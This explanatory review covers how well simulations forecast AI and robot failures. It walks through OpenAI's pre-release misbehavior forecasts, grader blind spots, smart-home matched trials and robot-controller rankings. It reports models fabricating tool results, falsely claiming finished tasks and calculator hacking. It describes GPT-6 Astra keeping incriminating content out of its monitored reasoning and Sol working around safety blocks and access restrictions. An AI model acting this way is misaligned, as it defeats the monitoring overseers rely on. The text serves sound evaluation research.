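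The comparison involves only two models, and the researchers generated their own video for Epona but used clips another team had published for Vista. The result shows that realism and accurate responses can diverge, but not how often. The program that inferred the maneuvers was also wrong about 6 percent of the time, which is too small an error to explain the difference between 33 and 54 percent.

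Oefinger and colleagues call the five levels an initial proposal. They tested L0, L1 and only one part of L2, how long a simulator stays accurate. Even that test compared the car's path with the command, not with how a real car would have moved. They have not tested L3 or L4, or shown that the levels are in the right order or sufficient together.

A language model that invents tool results is also a learned simulator. Asking a judge to tell its results from real ones mainly tests L0. To test L1, a developer could have Riley try to freeze a card that exists and one that does not, and check that only the first attempt succeeds. Under L2, the simulator would have to refuse a call to the new credit-limit tool instead of inventing a plausible result.

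L4 requires results from both simulation and the real setting. Even a high correlation between them would not be enough to support a predicted failure rate. For example, the video model tracked a robot controller's performance but underestimated its success rate.

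## Forecasts of model misbehavior checked after release

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Williams and colleagues forecast how often it would misbehave in each of 20 ways. They then measured the rates in about 700,000 conversations from real use. Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the measured rate. On the researchers' main test, however, the forecasts did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model.

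### How the researchers made the forecasts

The prefixes came from conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 wrote one reply to each. For every category, GPT-5 Thinking graded both these replies and the ones GPT-5.4 gave real users after release.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content, such as harassment, extremist propaganda and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

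The researchers also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. Altogether they used about 1.3 million conversations:

| Model | Conversations | Period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 200,000 | August 7 to November 11, 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | 200,000 | November 12 to December 9, 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 200,000 | December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 700,000 | March 12 to March 26, 2026 |

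All of the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees and ChatGPT Enterprise. They also left out traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and from the programming interface (API) that other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. A bank's agent built on GPT-5.4, for example, would not be in the sample. The results are therefore mainly evidence about a chatbot with some tools, and only weak evidence about agents that change files or accounts.

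The simulation also stops after a single reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates, but that may not hold for an agent whose early mistakes change the conditions it faces later.

### A forecast revised after release

The first forecasts appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated March 5. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and statistical tests on a public website on March 6. They describe this as before the release, but their measurement period was to begin seven days after release and began on March 12, which implies a release on March 5. The one-day discrepancy hardly matters, because the researchers later replaced these forecasts.

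After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so they made these forecasts without knowing the measured rates. But GPT-5.4 had already been in public use for more than six weeks, and the researchers could have formed impressions of it.

The revision made the harassment forecast less accurate. The system card estimated that 99.9534 percent of replies would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, which is equivalent to 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast was 36.5, but the measured rate was 63.4. The multiplicative error, the larger rate divided by the smaller, rose from about 1.4× to 1.7×.

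The researchers compared deployment simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first was that each rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The second used Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test made up of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. For each category of prohibited content the test covers, the researchers fitted a line relating three earlier models' test results to their measured rates, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate.

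After seeing the outcomes, they found a mistake in each comparison. A programming error had made the forecasts from Challenging Prompts worse than they should have been. Someone had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse. Williams and colleagues report the results for every version:

| Version | Closer than no-change forecast | *p* | Closer than Challenging Prompts | *p* |
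|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| April 20, with corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The researchers calculated *p* by taking the difference between the two forecasts' scores in each category and flipping the signs of these differences in every possible combination. They then counted the combinations whose average favored deployment simulation at least as strongly as the actual average did. Nine categories give 512 combinations, and 24 met this condition, so *p* is 24/512, or 0.047. Although this is below the usual threshold of 0.05, the researchers say the result should not count as confirmation, because the corrections came after they had seen the outcomes.

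Compared with the no-change forecast, deployment simulation did not come close to that threshold in any version. Correcting the one mistyped rate changed the average result from slightly favoring deployment simulation to slightly favoring the no-change forecast.

### Predicting the direction of change

Before a release, a developer may mainly want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues predicted this by comparing the simulated rates of the old and new models, so that errors common to both could cancel. They checked the predictions for nine categories of prohibited content across three releases:

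| Comparisons | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 27 correct | 16 of 27 |
| Measured rate changed by at least 1.5× | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Measured rate changed by less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

*The last two rows follow from the individual results that Williams and colleagues published.*

OpenAI emphasizes the second row, where deployment simulation was right 92 percent of the time and Challenging Prompts 54 percent. Much of that difference comes from the extremism category. No model produced extremist content in response to any of the Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong for all three releases. The test was indeed useless for detecting changes in extremism, but in the other categories, deployment simulation was right about 9 of 10 large changes and Challenging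 Prompts about 7 of 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, the two methods did equally well overall.

A developer can't use the 92 percent figure before a release, because nobody yet knows which rates will change by 1.5× or more. The developer knows only the size of the predicted change. Going by the published rates, deployment simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5× in 12 of the 27 comparisons. It was right about the direction in 10 of them, and seven of the changes turned out to be that large. A predicted large change is therefore useful evidence, but the actual change may be small or in the opposite direction. In the GPT-5.2 simulation, the rate of replies that gave unsafe help with self-harm fell from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, while the measured rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0. The simulation also predicted that the rate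 of help with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half, but the measured rate rose by a quarter.

### Predicting the rate

The predicted and measured rates for all three releases, 60 pairs in total, have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This sounds impressive, but most of it comes from lasting differences between categories. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and any forecast that gets such differences roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the no-change forecast does nearly as well:

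| | Deployment simulation | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on a logarithmic scale | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Median multiplicative error | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Errors larger than 2× | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Largest error | 21× | 5× |
| NMBE | −15.4% | −16.5% |
| CV(RMSE) | 69.5% | 50.2% |

*Calculated from the 20 rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4.*

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model passes off a browser calculation as a search. GPT-5.2 did this 11 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

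The simulation was much more accurate for lying about tools, which includes inventing their results. GPT-5.2's rate was 65 per 100,000. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 198.2 and the measured rate was 206.8. A no-change forecast cannot predict an increase like this, which is a good reason to run a simulation even if its average score is no better.

Deployment simulation was closer than a no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, and in 3 of the 9 others. Williams and colleagues suggest that the simulation has some fixed bias, which matters most where the true rate hardly changes. But dividing the categories this way also favors the simulation in the first group and the no-change forecast in the second, because the no-change forecast is off by exactly as much as the rate changes. In its summary of the research, OpenAI compares the two forecasts only for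 the large changes.

The choice of score also matters. For *N* replies, of which the grader flags *K*, a forecast rate *q* has an average score of

−[*K* ln *q* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *q*)] / *N*

A lower score is better, and the score is lowest when *q* equals the measured rate, *K*/*N*. Errors in common categories count for more because they affect more replies. The forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5× too low (127.2 against a measured 322.3), and this added more to the score than the 21× error for calculator hacking did. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favored deployment simulation. The overall result therefore depends on one of the 20 categories, and the study is too small to show that either forecast is generally better. Williams and colleagues say they care more about multiplicative errors than about this score, but multiplicative errors are harder to test statistically.

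### The building statistics applied to the forecasts

To calculate NMBE and CV(RMSE) for these forecasts, the 20 categories take the place of the months. The measured rates add up to 1,444.3 per 100,000 replies and the forecasts to 1,221.6, so

NMBE = (1,221.6 − 1,444.3) / 1,444.3 = −15.4%

The squared errors add up to about 50,404, so the root-mean-square error (RMSE) is √(50,404/20) = 50.2 per 100,000. The average measured rate is 72.2 per 100,000, so the CV(RMSE) is 50.2/72.2, or 69.5 percent.

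Both figures are far outside ASHRAE's limits for monthly data, 5 and 15 percent, but those limits are for calibrated models, so the design forecasts for LEED buildings are a fairer comparison. More than half of those buildings used at least 25 percent more or less energy than predicted, and 12 of GPT-5.4's 20 rates differed from the forecast by more than 25 percent.

A developer could not detect the failed forecast for calculator hacking from either statistic. The forecast for concealing uncertainty was too high by 92 per 100,000, and in the NMBE this error offsets almost half of the 195 per 100,000 by which the forecast for fabricated facts was too low. Fabricated facts account for three-quarters of the squared error in the CV(RMSE), and a perfect forecast for calculator hacking would have lowered the CV(RMSE) only from 69.5 to 68.7 percent. A developer therefore has to check the multiplicative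 error for each category separately, especially for rare but serious failures.

Adding the categories together can count the same reply more than once, whereas a building's monthly energy figures add up to its annual use without overlap. For example, a reply with an invented search result may be labeled as lying about a tool, fabricating a fact and claiming to have finished a task the model did not do. The total of 1,444.3 is therefore a count of labels, and the share of replies with at least one problem could be much lower than 1.4 percent.

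### Inaccurate surroundings and changed conversations

A forecast can fail because the simulation reproduces ChatGPT's software and tools inaccurately, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from its own conversations. Let *F* be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, *R* the simulated rate from GPT-5.4's own conversations, and *M* the measured rate. Then

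*F*/*M* = (*F*/*R*) × (*R*/*M*)

The first ratio on the right compares two simulations that differ only in their conversations. The second compares a simulation with reality for the same model and the same kind of conversations, so any difference beyond chance comes from the simulated surroundings. The two errors can cancel out, for example if the old conversations double the rate and the simulated surroundings halve it.

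The simulated surroundings caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced the surroundings perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by 21×, so the surroundings must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation. For coding agents, the researchers have built a tool simulator to reduce these errors.

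This is encouraging for OpenAI, which can improve its software more easily than it can predict what users will do. But the published breakdown of the error covers only GPT-5.4, and changed conversations may have mattered more for GPT-5.2. The forecast made from GPT-5.1's conversations was that GPT-5.2 would help with violent wrongdoing 6.2 times per 100,000 replies. A later simulation, apparently using GPT-5.2's own conversations, gave 26.2, close to the measured rate of 24.9. For prohibited sexual content, the forecast was 37.8, the later simulation gave 100.3, and the measured rate was 88.7. Unless the researchers also changed their software between the two simulations, most of the error in these forecasts came from using the older conversations.

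The timing of the conversations may explain some of this. In a typical category, the measured rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it did from one model to the next, although the largest differences were between models. OpenAI's updates to the model's instructions may have caused some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues drew their prefixes from a long period and now think that using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

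Before release, a developer can measure the error from the surroundings by simulating the current model on its own conversations, and could then multiply the new model's forecast by the ratio of the current model's measured rate to its simulated rate. For harassment, GPT-5.2's measured rate was 56.0 and its simulated rate was 37.6, so the corrected forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been 36.5 × 56.0/37.6, or about 54, much closer to the measured 63.4. For sexual content, however, the same correction lowers the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the measured 110. The correction clearly improves only four of the forecasts for the nine categories with published figures. Multiplying predicted energy savings by the ratio of actual to predicted bills had similarly mixed results in the two simulated Las Vegas houses.

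### One grader for both counts

Because the same graders produced both the forecasts and the measured rates, comparing the two can't reveal the graders' own mistakes. If a grader catches a share *s* of the true failures *T* and also raises *f* false alarms, it counts about

*sT* + *f*

in the simulation and again after release. Suppose a model conceals its uncertainty in 100 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 40 of them. A perfect simulation predicts 40, the production count is 40, and the forecast looks exactly right although the grader missed most of the failures.

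Comparing two models' failure counts is reliable only if the grader catches the same share of failures for both. Suppose the old model has 50 failures and the grader catches 80 percent of them, while the new model has 100 that are harder to detect and the grader catches 40 percent. The grader would count 40 failures for each model. The simulation would correctly predict no change in the count, even though the true failure rate had doubled.

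False alarms can also make a forecast look better than it is. A grader that wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 10,000 adds about 10 per 100,000 to both the predicted and measured rates. The measured rate for help with non-violent wrongdoing was 11.4 per 100,000, so false alarms would account for most of it. The agreement between forecast and outcome would then mainly show that the grader makes the same mistake consistently.

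OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives examples of such mistakes. In one test built from difficult prompts, GPT-5.5 appeared to produce more hateful content than its predecessor, but OpenAI found that users had asked the model to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's policies allow. OpenAI also suspects that automatically removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms for fabricated facts, the category that determined the result of the comparison with the no-change forecast.

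Williams and colleagues reply that they used graders OpenAI had already validated for earlier system cards, and they acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. This is a reasonable answer for their main question, which is whether a simulation can predict what a fixed grader will count after release. A developer who wants to know how often the model actually misbehaves would also need to know what share of failures each grader misses, both in the simulation and in real use.

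OpenAI has published such figures for a different grader, which it uses to monitor its employees' coding agents. The monitor recognized the seriousness of the misbehavior 97.6 percent of the time on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labeled as serious, and 69 percent of the time on 63 borderline cases. If earlier monitoring had brought those transcripts to OpenAI's attention, both figures would be too optimistic, because the sample would leave out failures that the earlier monitoring had missed.

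OpenAI also tested how the monitor handles unfamiliar misbehavior by removing the description of a category from its instructions and showing it examples of that category. The monitor still rated 95 percent of the serious cases at or above the second-highest level OpenAI used for real transcripts, but it rated fewer than half as serious. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts rated serious or above, so they would probably have missed many of these cases.

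A second way of measuring could catch failures that the grader misses. People could read a random sample of the replies that the grader passed, but they would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one failure of a kind that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a less laborious method, in which a model looks for signs of failure in users' responses. For example, a user who objects that a link does not exist may expose a fabrication that the grader accepted. This method works only after release, because users don't respond to simulated replies.

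### Forecasts from public conversations

ChatGPT conversations are private, so outside researchers usually can't replay them. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could replace them. This public collection holds a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, from users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting others publish what they wrote. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

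Forecasts from WildChat conversations had an average multiplicative error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 percent of comparisons, where guessing would get 50 percent. An outsider could use WildChat to estimate roughly how common a failure is, but would often be wrong about which model misbehaves less.

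*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the measured rate. This margin is wide but still informative for failures whose rates span four orders of magnitude. WildChat conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to its rate in real use, even though those old conversations came from models that did not show this behavior.

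For six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, they report forecast errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. They must have averaged these errors differently from their other results, because they also report an average error of only 3.6× for the eight deception-related categories, which include all six. A few extremely inaccurate forecasts most likely explain the difference. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3 percent contain only a greeting, so they offer few opportunities for an agent's typical failures.

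Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect deception. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from the grader, the average error for the deception-related categories rose from 3.6× to 4.0×. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, since a confident-sounding reply may not show that the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that Anthropic researchers had also tested with Petri, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. But without failure rates from the other companies' products, this only shows that the two tests agree. They warn that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have favored other OpenAI models. Repeating the ranking with a different judge changed little, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

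### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts with its new models. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, it predicted about 56 harassing replies per 100,000, compared with the 63.4 it later reported for GPT-5.4. OpenAI called the method experimental and said it had found significant biases in some estimates when it simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations.

OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 as a coding agent for its employees and predicted slightly more misbehavior than with GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. Serious misbehavior occurred in 0.01 percent of cases in the simulations of both models. If OpenAI used the roughly 120,000 task records that Williams and colleagues describe, that is about 12 serious cases per model, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the models. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called the graph of these results hard to read, which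 matters because outsiders need the exact numbers to check the forecast later.

The forecast for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was more favorable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, in which Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehavior than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader judged misbehavior by reading the model's reasoning. But OpenAI found that Astra controls what appears in its reasoning better than Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehavior that the grader no longer detects.

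Missed failures could explain the whole drop only if the grader caught Astra's serious failures at less than half the rate it caught Sol's. Other tests make that unlikely. In one, after a second model blocked a command as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the block in 5 percent of attempts and Astra never did. In another, Sol tried to work around access restrictions in 64 percent of attempts, compared with 19 percent for Astra. These tests use invented situations, so they support the direction of the forecast but not its size.

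OpenAI published its forecasts for GPT-5.5 and Astra when it released the models, before it could check the forecasts against real use. The results for GPT-5.4 have received little outside scrutiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, for example, reports the 92 percent figure but not that the simulation was no more accurate than the no-change forecast. Outsiders can compare the registered forecasts with the rates that OpenAI reports, but they can't count the failures themselves because the conversations are private. OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the graders, made the forecasts and measured the outcomes. NABERS agreements, by contrast, assign the review and the final rating to different parties.

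## Matched trials in simulation and in the real setting

In a matched trial, researchers run each scenario in both the simulator and the real setting, judge both runs by the same rule, and count how many scenarios pass in the simulator but fail in the real setting. Oefinger and colleagues reserve the top level of their scheme for simulators with this kind of evidence. OpenAI instead checked its forecasts by comparing failure rates in two large sets of replies, which can't show whether a particular reply that passed in simulation would also have passed in ChatGPT.

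### False clearance and overall agreement

A false clearance is a pass in simulation followed by a failure of the same property in the real setting. Its rate is a conditional probability:

P(failure in reality | pass in simulation)

Overall agreement is the probability that both verdicts are the same, whether pass or fail. A simulator can score well on agreement and badly on false clearance:

| | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
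|---|---|---|
| Pass in both | 90 | 10 |
| Pass in simulation, fail in reality | 10 | 10 |
| Fail in both | 0 | 80 |
| Overall agreement | 90% | 90% |
| False clearance rate | 10% | 50% |

*Invented results from 100 matched trials of each simulator.*

A developer who releases whatever passes would be wrong one time in ten with Simulator 1 and half the time with Simulator 2. Most of Simulator 2's agreement comes from 80 tasks that the agent fails both in simulation and in reality. The false clearance rate doesn't count cases where the agent fails in simulation but passes in reality. Those errors waste the developer's time but don't let a faulty agent through. A simulator that passes almost nothing may also have a low false clearance rate, so the rate means little without the number of passes.

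### Four meanings of success for a light switch

In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran matched trials in a smart home. They imagined an agent that notices the family car leaving, then turns off the lights and a space heater's plug. They tested ordinary lights instead of a heater because a heater left on is dangerous.

In the main trials, a fixed plan switched one of two lights on or off and checked the result after a set delay, which could be as short as 0.05 seconds. SimuHome, a public smart-home simulator, passed all 240 trials. In the real home, the result depended on the definition of success:

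| Definition | Condition for success | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The software shows the new state as soon as the command returns | 240 |
| Reported state | The software shows the new state when the plan checks it | 20 |
| Observable effect | A camera sees the new state at the time of the check | 42 |
| Settled outcome | The light has changed once it has had time to finish | 0 |

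The camera recorded 42 failures, all when a light was checked within a quarter of a second of a command to turn it off. The software had failed to show the new state in only 20 trials, so in at least 22 trials it reported that the light was off while the camera showed it still on.

The 42 failures give a false clearance rate of 17.5 percent. This rate can't be generalized to all smart homes because it depends on how many checks came after a very short delay, and the researchers chose the delays. The delay matters when an agent acts on what it finds, for example by sending a second command or telling the owner that the heater is off, but few people would mind a lamp going out a quarter of a second late. Timing also affects scores within a simulator. Zhan and colleagues cite a SimuHome result in which waiting three seconds before checking raised one agent's success at light-changing tasks from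 44 to 62 percent.

The settled outcome never failed in 240 trials. If the trials had been independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate below 1.25 percent, but they were not independent and involved two lights in one home.

Riley's bank would also have to decide whether a card freeze counts as complete when the tool call returns, when the database lists the card as frozen, or when a shop's terminal declines the card. A simulated database can confirm the first two, but a thief could still use the card until terminals decline it.

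### When a verdict counts

Zhan and colleagues used the camera's footage as evidence only if the camera could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one. The difference in brightness had to be at least 10 units and at least 20 times the typical variation between frames. When the camera failed this check, or other evidence was missing, the trial ended in an abstention, which counts as neither a pass nor a failure. Two early sessions were invalid because the camera failed the check. At midday the lamps hardly stood out from the daylight, and at dusk the camera could not tell one lamp from the other.

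Counting such trials as agreement would have lowered the false clearance rate without any evidence of agreement. Leaving them out can also bias the rate, for instance if lights fail more often in conditions where the camera can't see them. Zhan and colleagues therefore publish the number of abstentions next to each rate.

With a live agent, the two runs match only if the agent takes the intended action. An agent that plans its steps before carrying them out took the intended action in all 32 physical trials. The camera detected 12 failures at the time of the check, and again none remained once the lights had settled. Another agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, took the intended action in only 23 of 32 trials, did something else in six, and did nothing in three. Its success rate was below the 80 percent that the researchers required, so they reported no false clearance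 rate for it. In separate simulator tests, an agent of this type reached 100 percent after the researchers replaced its language model and the service that ran it.

Most of the physical evidence therefore comes from fixed commands. These test whether the simulated home behaves like the real one, but they provide much less evidence about whether an agent would choose the right command.

### Predicting which passes will fail

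Running every scenario in a real home would defeat the purpose of a simulator. Zhan and colleagues tried to learn from a limited number of matched trials which other passes were likely to fail. They grouped the trials by definition of success, by direction (on or off) and by the path that the command takes through the home's devices. If *k* of the *n* passes in a group failed in reality, they estimated the risk for that group as

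(*k* + ½) / (*n* + 1)

Five failures in 20 passes give a risk of 26 percent, and no failures in 20 give 2.4 percent instead of zero. The researchers finalized this risk profile before testing it on a path they had never measured with physical devices, in which a door sensor triggers a lamp. The passes came from the home's real control software connected to virtual devices, not from SimuHome. The test therefore shows how well the profile predicts failures that physical devices add, and only indirectly how well it would predict a simulator's errors.

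They scored each prediction by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Prediction | First 3 sessions | Later 8 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent risk for every pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| One risk for each path and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Lookup of each device's past response times | 0.164 | 0.034 |
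| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

*Scores for failures that the camera detected.*

The camera recorded 7 failures in 36 trials in the first group of sessions and 31 in 96 in the second. Predicting each group's overall failure rate for every trial in it would have scored 0.157 and 0.219, though this would have required knowing the rates in advance. The risk profile scored better in both groups. In all eleven sessions, it also beat the second prediction in the table, which the researchers had named as the main comparison for the later sessions.

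The simple lookup, however, beat the risk profile in seven of the eight later sessions. Zhan and colleagues suggest that remembering how each device behaved works best when conditions stay the same, while the profile may work better when they change. The later sessions could not test this hypothesis well, because they all took place on one day with curtains controlling the light. Six of the eight produced identical outcomes in all 12 trials. The reported *p*-value of 0.0039 is the chance of winning eight fair coin tosses in a row, which is valid only if the sessions were independent, and these largely repeated one another. All the evidence for the profile comes from one home and one path.

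### A second simulator and two more sites

A developer who can't run real trials might use a second simulator as a check. Zhan and colleagues ran 160 of the light trials in another public simulator, S5-HES. Its results matched SimuHome's in every case that both could evaluate, so the check revealed none of SimuHome's false clearances.

Requiring both simulators to pass a trial lowered the false clearance rate for observable effects from 30 in 160 (18.8 percent) to 21 in 120 (17.5 percent). The whole improvement came from dropping the 40 trials with a delay of 0.05 seconds, which S5-HES could not be used to judge because it updates its simulated home only every 0.1 seconds. Judkoff and colleagues' tests with several building programs have the same weakness.

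The researchers repeated the matched trials in an office (120 trials) and a second home (80 trials). They found no false clearances in completion, reported state or settled outcome. At both sites, the relays that switch the lamps report a new state only after the device confirms it, so there is no interval in which the software can be wrong. This is good evidence that how a device reports its state matters more than which building it is in. It doesn't show that the 42 failures in the first home were unusual, because neither site's camera was fast enough to judge changes within a fraction of a second, and the trials that required this ended in abstentions.

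### Rankings of robot controllers

Robotics researchers more often ask whether a simulator ranks controllers correctly, as Kadian and colleagues (2020) did in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. Drawing on early work on this question, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) concludes that researchers should judge a simulator by paired measurements rather than by how realistic it looks.

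A 2026 study found the closest match in *RoboWorld* (2026). Its simulator is a learned video model that generates what a robot's camera would see after each action, and GPT-4o judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. The researchers used it to repeat the tasks of RoboArena, a real-world robot benchmark, with eight controllers. Each simulated run shared only its opening image with the real one. The simulated ranking of the controllers closely matched the real one, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* gives the correlation as 0.989. The simulations took a total of 100 GPU-hours on H100 chips. The correlation was lower with fewer trials, so a ranking based on only a handful of tasks is likely to be less reliable.

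Other studies found weaker agreement:

- **Five controllers in SimplerEnv.** *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared the rankings from this simulator with published results from real robots. Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.60. Without ties, that means the simulator ordered eight of the ten pairs correctly.
- **A company's own benchmark.** X Square Robot adjusted its simulated robot arms until they moved to within millimeters of the real ones. According to its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), simulated and real scores still had a correlation of only 0.84.

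A wrong ranking matters less if the controllers are almost equally good. *SimFoundry* (2026) describes a measure that accounts for this, called mean maximum rank violation. For each controller, researchers take the largest difference in real performance between it and any controller that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then average these differences over all controllers. In the SimplerEnv comparison the result was 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points, so the mistakes mostly involved controllers with similar success rates.

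### Why a correct ranking does not give a failure rate

Suppose a developer tests three versions of an agent:

| Version | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 20% |
| C | 3% | 30% |

A simulator can rank versions of an agent perfectly, with a correlation of exactly 1, and still predict failure rates that are all too low by a factor of ten. Multiplying all the simulated rates by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the correlation, so correlation can't reveal either kind of error. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) provides a real example. For each of four tasks, the researchers started robots from the same 20 arrangements in simulation and in reality. The scores were strongly correlated but slightly higher in simulation. The researchers reasonably conclude that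 a controller with a large lead in simulation will probably lead in reality too. They drew the arrangements from the same kinds of situations used to train the simulator, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

A simulation can match an agent's real failure rate and still produce false clearances, which are trials the agent passes in simulation but fails in the real setting. If an agent fails 10 of 100 trials in simulation and a different 10 in the real setting, both failure rates are 10 percent, but 10 of the 90 simulated passes, or 11 percent, are false clearances.

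A developer can use a few matched trials to correct a simulated rate. Suppose a controller succeeds in 80 percent of a very large number of simulated trials. In 50 matched trials, it succeeds 41 times in simulation and 36 times in reality, a difference of 10 percentage points. The corrected estimate of its real success rate is 70 percent. If simulated and real outcomes vary equally, the variance of this estimate is

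2(1 − *ρ*)

times the variance of an estimate from the 50 real trials alone, where *ρ* is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes of the same trial. At *ρ* = 0.9 the variance falls by 80 percent, which is worth as much as running 250 real trials. At *ρ* = 0.5 there is no gain, and below that the simulation makes the estimate worse. A better method would give a poor simulation less weight, but could not get much information out of it. This agrees with the results of SureSim, a method for combining simulated and real robot trials that *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes. When the correlation was low, adding simulated trials did not improve on the real ones.

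The *ρ* in this formula applies to individual trials, whereas RoboWorld's 0.989 applies to the overall scores of eight controllers. A simulator can rank controllers almost perfectly and still predict poorly which trials will fail. *When the World Is the Test Suite* recommends that researchers report how many paired real trials they ran, and notes that most studies of robots controlled by code-writing agents have none.

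### What driving rules require of a simulation

According to Zhan and colleagues, the closest comparison of individual verdicts before SimVerity came from self-driving cars. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont and colleagues, 2020) compared scenarios in simulation with the same scenarios on a test track. A track lets researchers repeat dangerous situations safely. But it is closed to traffic and uses dummies in place of pedestrians, so a car that passes in simulation and on the track could still fail on a public road.

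Regulators have had to decide when a simulation counts as evidence that such a car is safe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must:

1. State what the simulation will test, along with its assumptions and known limits.
2. Justify the difference it will tolerate between simulated and real results.
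3. Compare the two in scenarios that cover the intended driving conditions as fully as possible.
4. Find the inputs that affect the results most, and estimate how uncertain the results are.
5. Add safety margins where that uncertainty requires them.
6. Keep every version of the simulation that produced results for approval, and document it in a handbook.

The approval authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests. Its assessment determines the conditions under which the simulation's results count. This follows Sargent's principle that a model is valid only for a stated purpose. Unlike ASHRAE's Guideline 14, the regulation sets no numerical limit on the error. A fixed limit would be hard to write for tools that simulate anything from one sensor to a whole city street. Without one, much depends on how closely the authority examines the error tolerance the manufacturer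 has chosen.

The manufacturer must validate enough scenarios for the simulation to perform "in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". This seems impossible to prove in full; matched trials can make it more plausible, but the simulation could still be wrong about a scenario that nobody has run in reality.

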